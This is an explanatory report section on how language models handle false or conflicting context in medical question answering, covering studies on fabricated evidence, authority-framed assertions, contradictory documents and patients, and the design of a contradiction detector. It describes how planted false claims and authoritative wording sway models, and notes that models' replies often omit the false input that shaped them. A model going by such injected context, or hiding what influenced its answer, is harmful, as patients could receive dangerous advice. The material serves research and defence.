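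A false claim can mislead a model without supporting evidence. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) reused 8,627 of these questions to compare the fabricated evidence with a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time when given the evidence and 49% when given the assertion. The assertion raised that rate by 71 points when it came from an authority and by 4 when it came from a patient.

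A model that discounts patients' claims is less likely to be misled by rumours they read online. But patients are also a common source of allergy information, so the model could dismiss a true warning.

### Documents and patients that disagree

In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on conflicting sources. They collected 920 pairs of documents that give opposite answers to yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Scientific evidence settles each question. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the eight models.

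| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The paper states that conflicting documents made every model less accurate than having no document, but its own results show that GPT-4o improved whichever document came first. GPT-4o was also 13.4 points more accurate when the correct document came first than when it came second. A document's position doesn't make it more reliable, so position is a poor basis for settling a conflict.

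The prompt told models to answer from the supplied text, so a model that always followed this instruction would score close to zero when the document was incorrect. GPT-4o's score of 64.5% with an incorrect document therefore includes many correct answers that went against the instruction.

These figures also show how reliable a source has to be before it helps. If a share q of the documents is correct, giving GPT-4o a single document raises its accuracy when

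$$97.5\,q + 64.5\,(1 - q) > 77.5$$

which holds when q is above about 39%. For Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, the same calculation gives 71%. The estimates come from only 81 different questions, so they are rough, but the difference is large. A search tool that returned the right answer half the time would help GPT-4o and harm Meditron3-8B.

Patients contradict themselves too. *Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 medical conversations in English and Chinese in which the patient made the doctor's job harder, and 91 of these contained a contradiction. In one, a parent mentions giving a baby millet porridge and then says that the family has added no new foods. A model failed if it relied on contradictory statements without resolving the conflict. Llama-3.1-8B failed in 24 of the 91 conversations, GPT-4 in 13 and GPT-5 in 2.

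An instruction describing the mistakes to avoid cut GPT-4's failures from 30 to one across all 692 conversations, but it also raised unnecessary corrections from three to 45 in 352 ordinary conversations. GPT-5 changed less. Its failures fell from three to one, and its unnecessary corrections rose from one to six. These counts come from an LLM judge that agreed with human reviewers only 78% of the time, so small differences mean little.

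Some contradictions can be resolved without asking a question. In one of the paper's examples, a patient apologises and adds that she did spend a few days in hospital, for a caesarean. She appears to be correcting herself, so a doctor would use the later statement.

### Which statement prevails

Read as strict logic, the definition of a context-contradicting recommendation breaks down when the context is inconsistent. Anything follows from "she is allergic to penicillin" and "she is not allergic to penicillin", so both giving and withholding amoxicillin would contradict the context. A detector therefore has to replace C, the whole context, with C*, a consistent selection of the statements that prevail:

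$$C^{*} \subseteq C, \qquad C^{*} \wedge K \Rightarrow O(\neg a)$$

It can make that selection using each statement's source, date and verification, as in these examples:

| Entries in the record | Which prevails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An old penicillin allergy, and a later note that an allergist tested her and removed it | The allergist's note | It is later and rests on a test |
| An allergy that an allergist confirmed, and a later form reading "no known allergies" | The allergy, until someone checks | The form is later but nobody verified it |
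| Two undated notes that disagree | Neither | Nothing in the record settles it |
| Five notes that repeat an allergy, and one test that rules it out | The test | The five may be copies of one entry |

The last case matters because staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like confirmed history, as Linzmayer and Elhadad point out. A program that counted mentions would treat the copies as independent support.

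A detector should also identify each entry's source from the record system's authorship data rather than from the entry's wording. Anyone can write "according to the guideline", and Zhou and colleagues' results show that such wording is effective at swaying models.

### Three positions on following the context

A developer could have a model follow its context strictly, override the context with medical knowledge, or point out any conflict and ask about it. Two cases help compare these policies. In one, an allergist has confirmed a woman's penicillin allergy, and her doctor asks how to treat her chest infection. In the other, a patient asks what to take for high blood pressure, and a search returns an article reporting that mustard gas lowers it.

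| Position | Verified allergy | Article about mustard gas |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the context | Avoids amoxicillin | Recommends a poison |
| Let knowledge override | Probably avoids amoxicillin, but could dismiss the entry | Rejects the article |
| Name the conflict and ask | Explains why amoxicillin is unsuitable, but has nothing to ask | Explains that the article is dangerous, but has nothing to ask |

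The best argument for following the context is that it contains facts the model could not otherwise know. Medical training cannot reveal that this particular woman had anaphylaxis. The context can also be more recent than the training, as with the search result in *Trust but Verify* that listed rofecoxib as withdrawn. But strictly following the context offers no protection from the mustard gas article.

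Medical knowledge is enough to reject that article, since no plausible discovery would make mustard gas a sensible treatment for blood pressure. But a model may wrongly use a general truth to dismiss a fact about one person. For example, many recorded penicillin allergies turn out to be mistaken, but that is no reason to doubt one that an allergist has confirmed. A model's knowledge can also be out of date or wrong. GPT-4o answered more than a fifth of the HealthContradict questions incorrectly when given no document.

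Asking the user makes sense when a record contains two undated notes that disagree. In both test cases the evidence is already clear, so a question would only cause delay. It still helps for the model to point out the conflict, so that the doctor knows why the usual antibiotic is unsuitable and the patient is warned about the article. But Li and colleagues found that a model that looks too hard for conflicts also corrects people who have said nothing wrong.

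Patient records and retrieved articles need different policies. A sensible default is to trust the record on facts about the patient unless a better-verified entry contradicts it, to let well-established knowledge of serious harm override an article, and to ask when neither settles the matter. An unfamiliar contraindication in a retrieved article is still difficult to handle, because it could be a fabrication or a genuine new warning. Avoiding the drug while someone checks does little harm if there is a good alternative, but could be dangerous if there isn't.

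### What a detector should report

One of the altered discharge notes in the *Lancet Digital Health* study told a patient with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk. If a model advises against relying on it, the reply contradicts its context but is right. A detector that labelled this reply "model error" would be wrong, and training a model to avoid such labels would teach it to repeat false advice.

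The detector should therefore use the label "contradiction found" and show the two passages, with no judgment about which is wrong. For the woman with the chest infection, it would show the allergy entry, "penicillin (anaphylaxis)", with its date and author, and the recommendation, "Start amoxicillin 500 mg every 8 hours". If two entries in her record conflict, the detector should show both so that her doctor can decide which to trust.

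The detector has to find the wrong information in the context on its own, because a reply often leaves out the information that shaped it. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, GPT-5.4's visible replies left out the false assertion in 87% of cases and the fabricated evidence in 52%.

Anyone evaluating such a detector needs to count separately how many of its flags mark a real conflict and in how many of those conflicts the model was wrong. Only the first count measures the detector's performance.

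A detector that only compares a reply with its context would not flag a reply that recommends mustard gas because an article did, since the two agree. The detector must also compare the article with independent medical knowledge. It can use the same label for this comparison, with the article's claim as one passage and a toxicology reference as the other.
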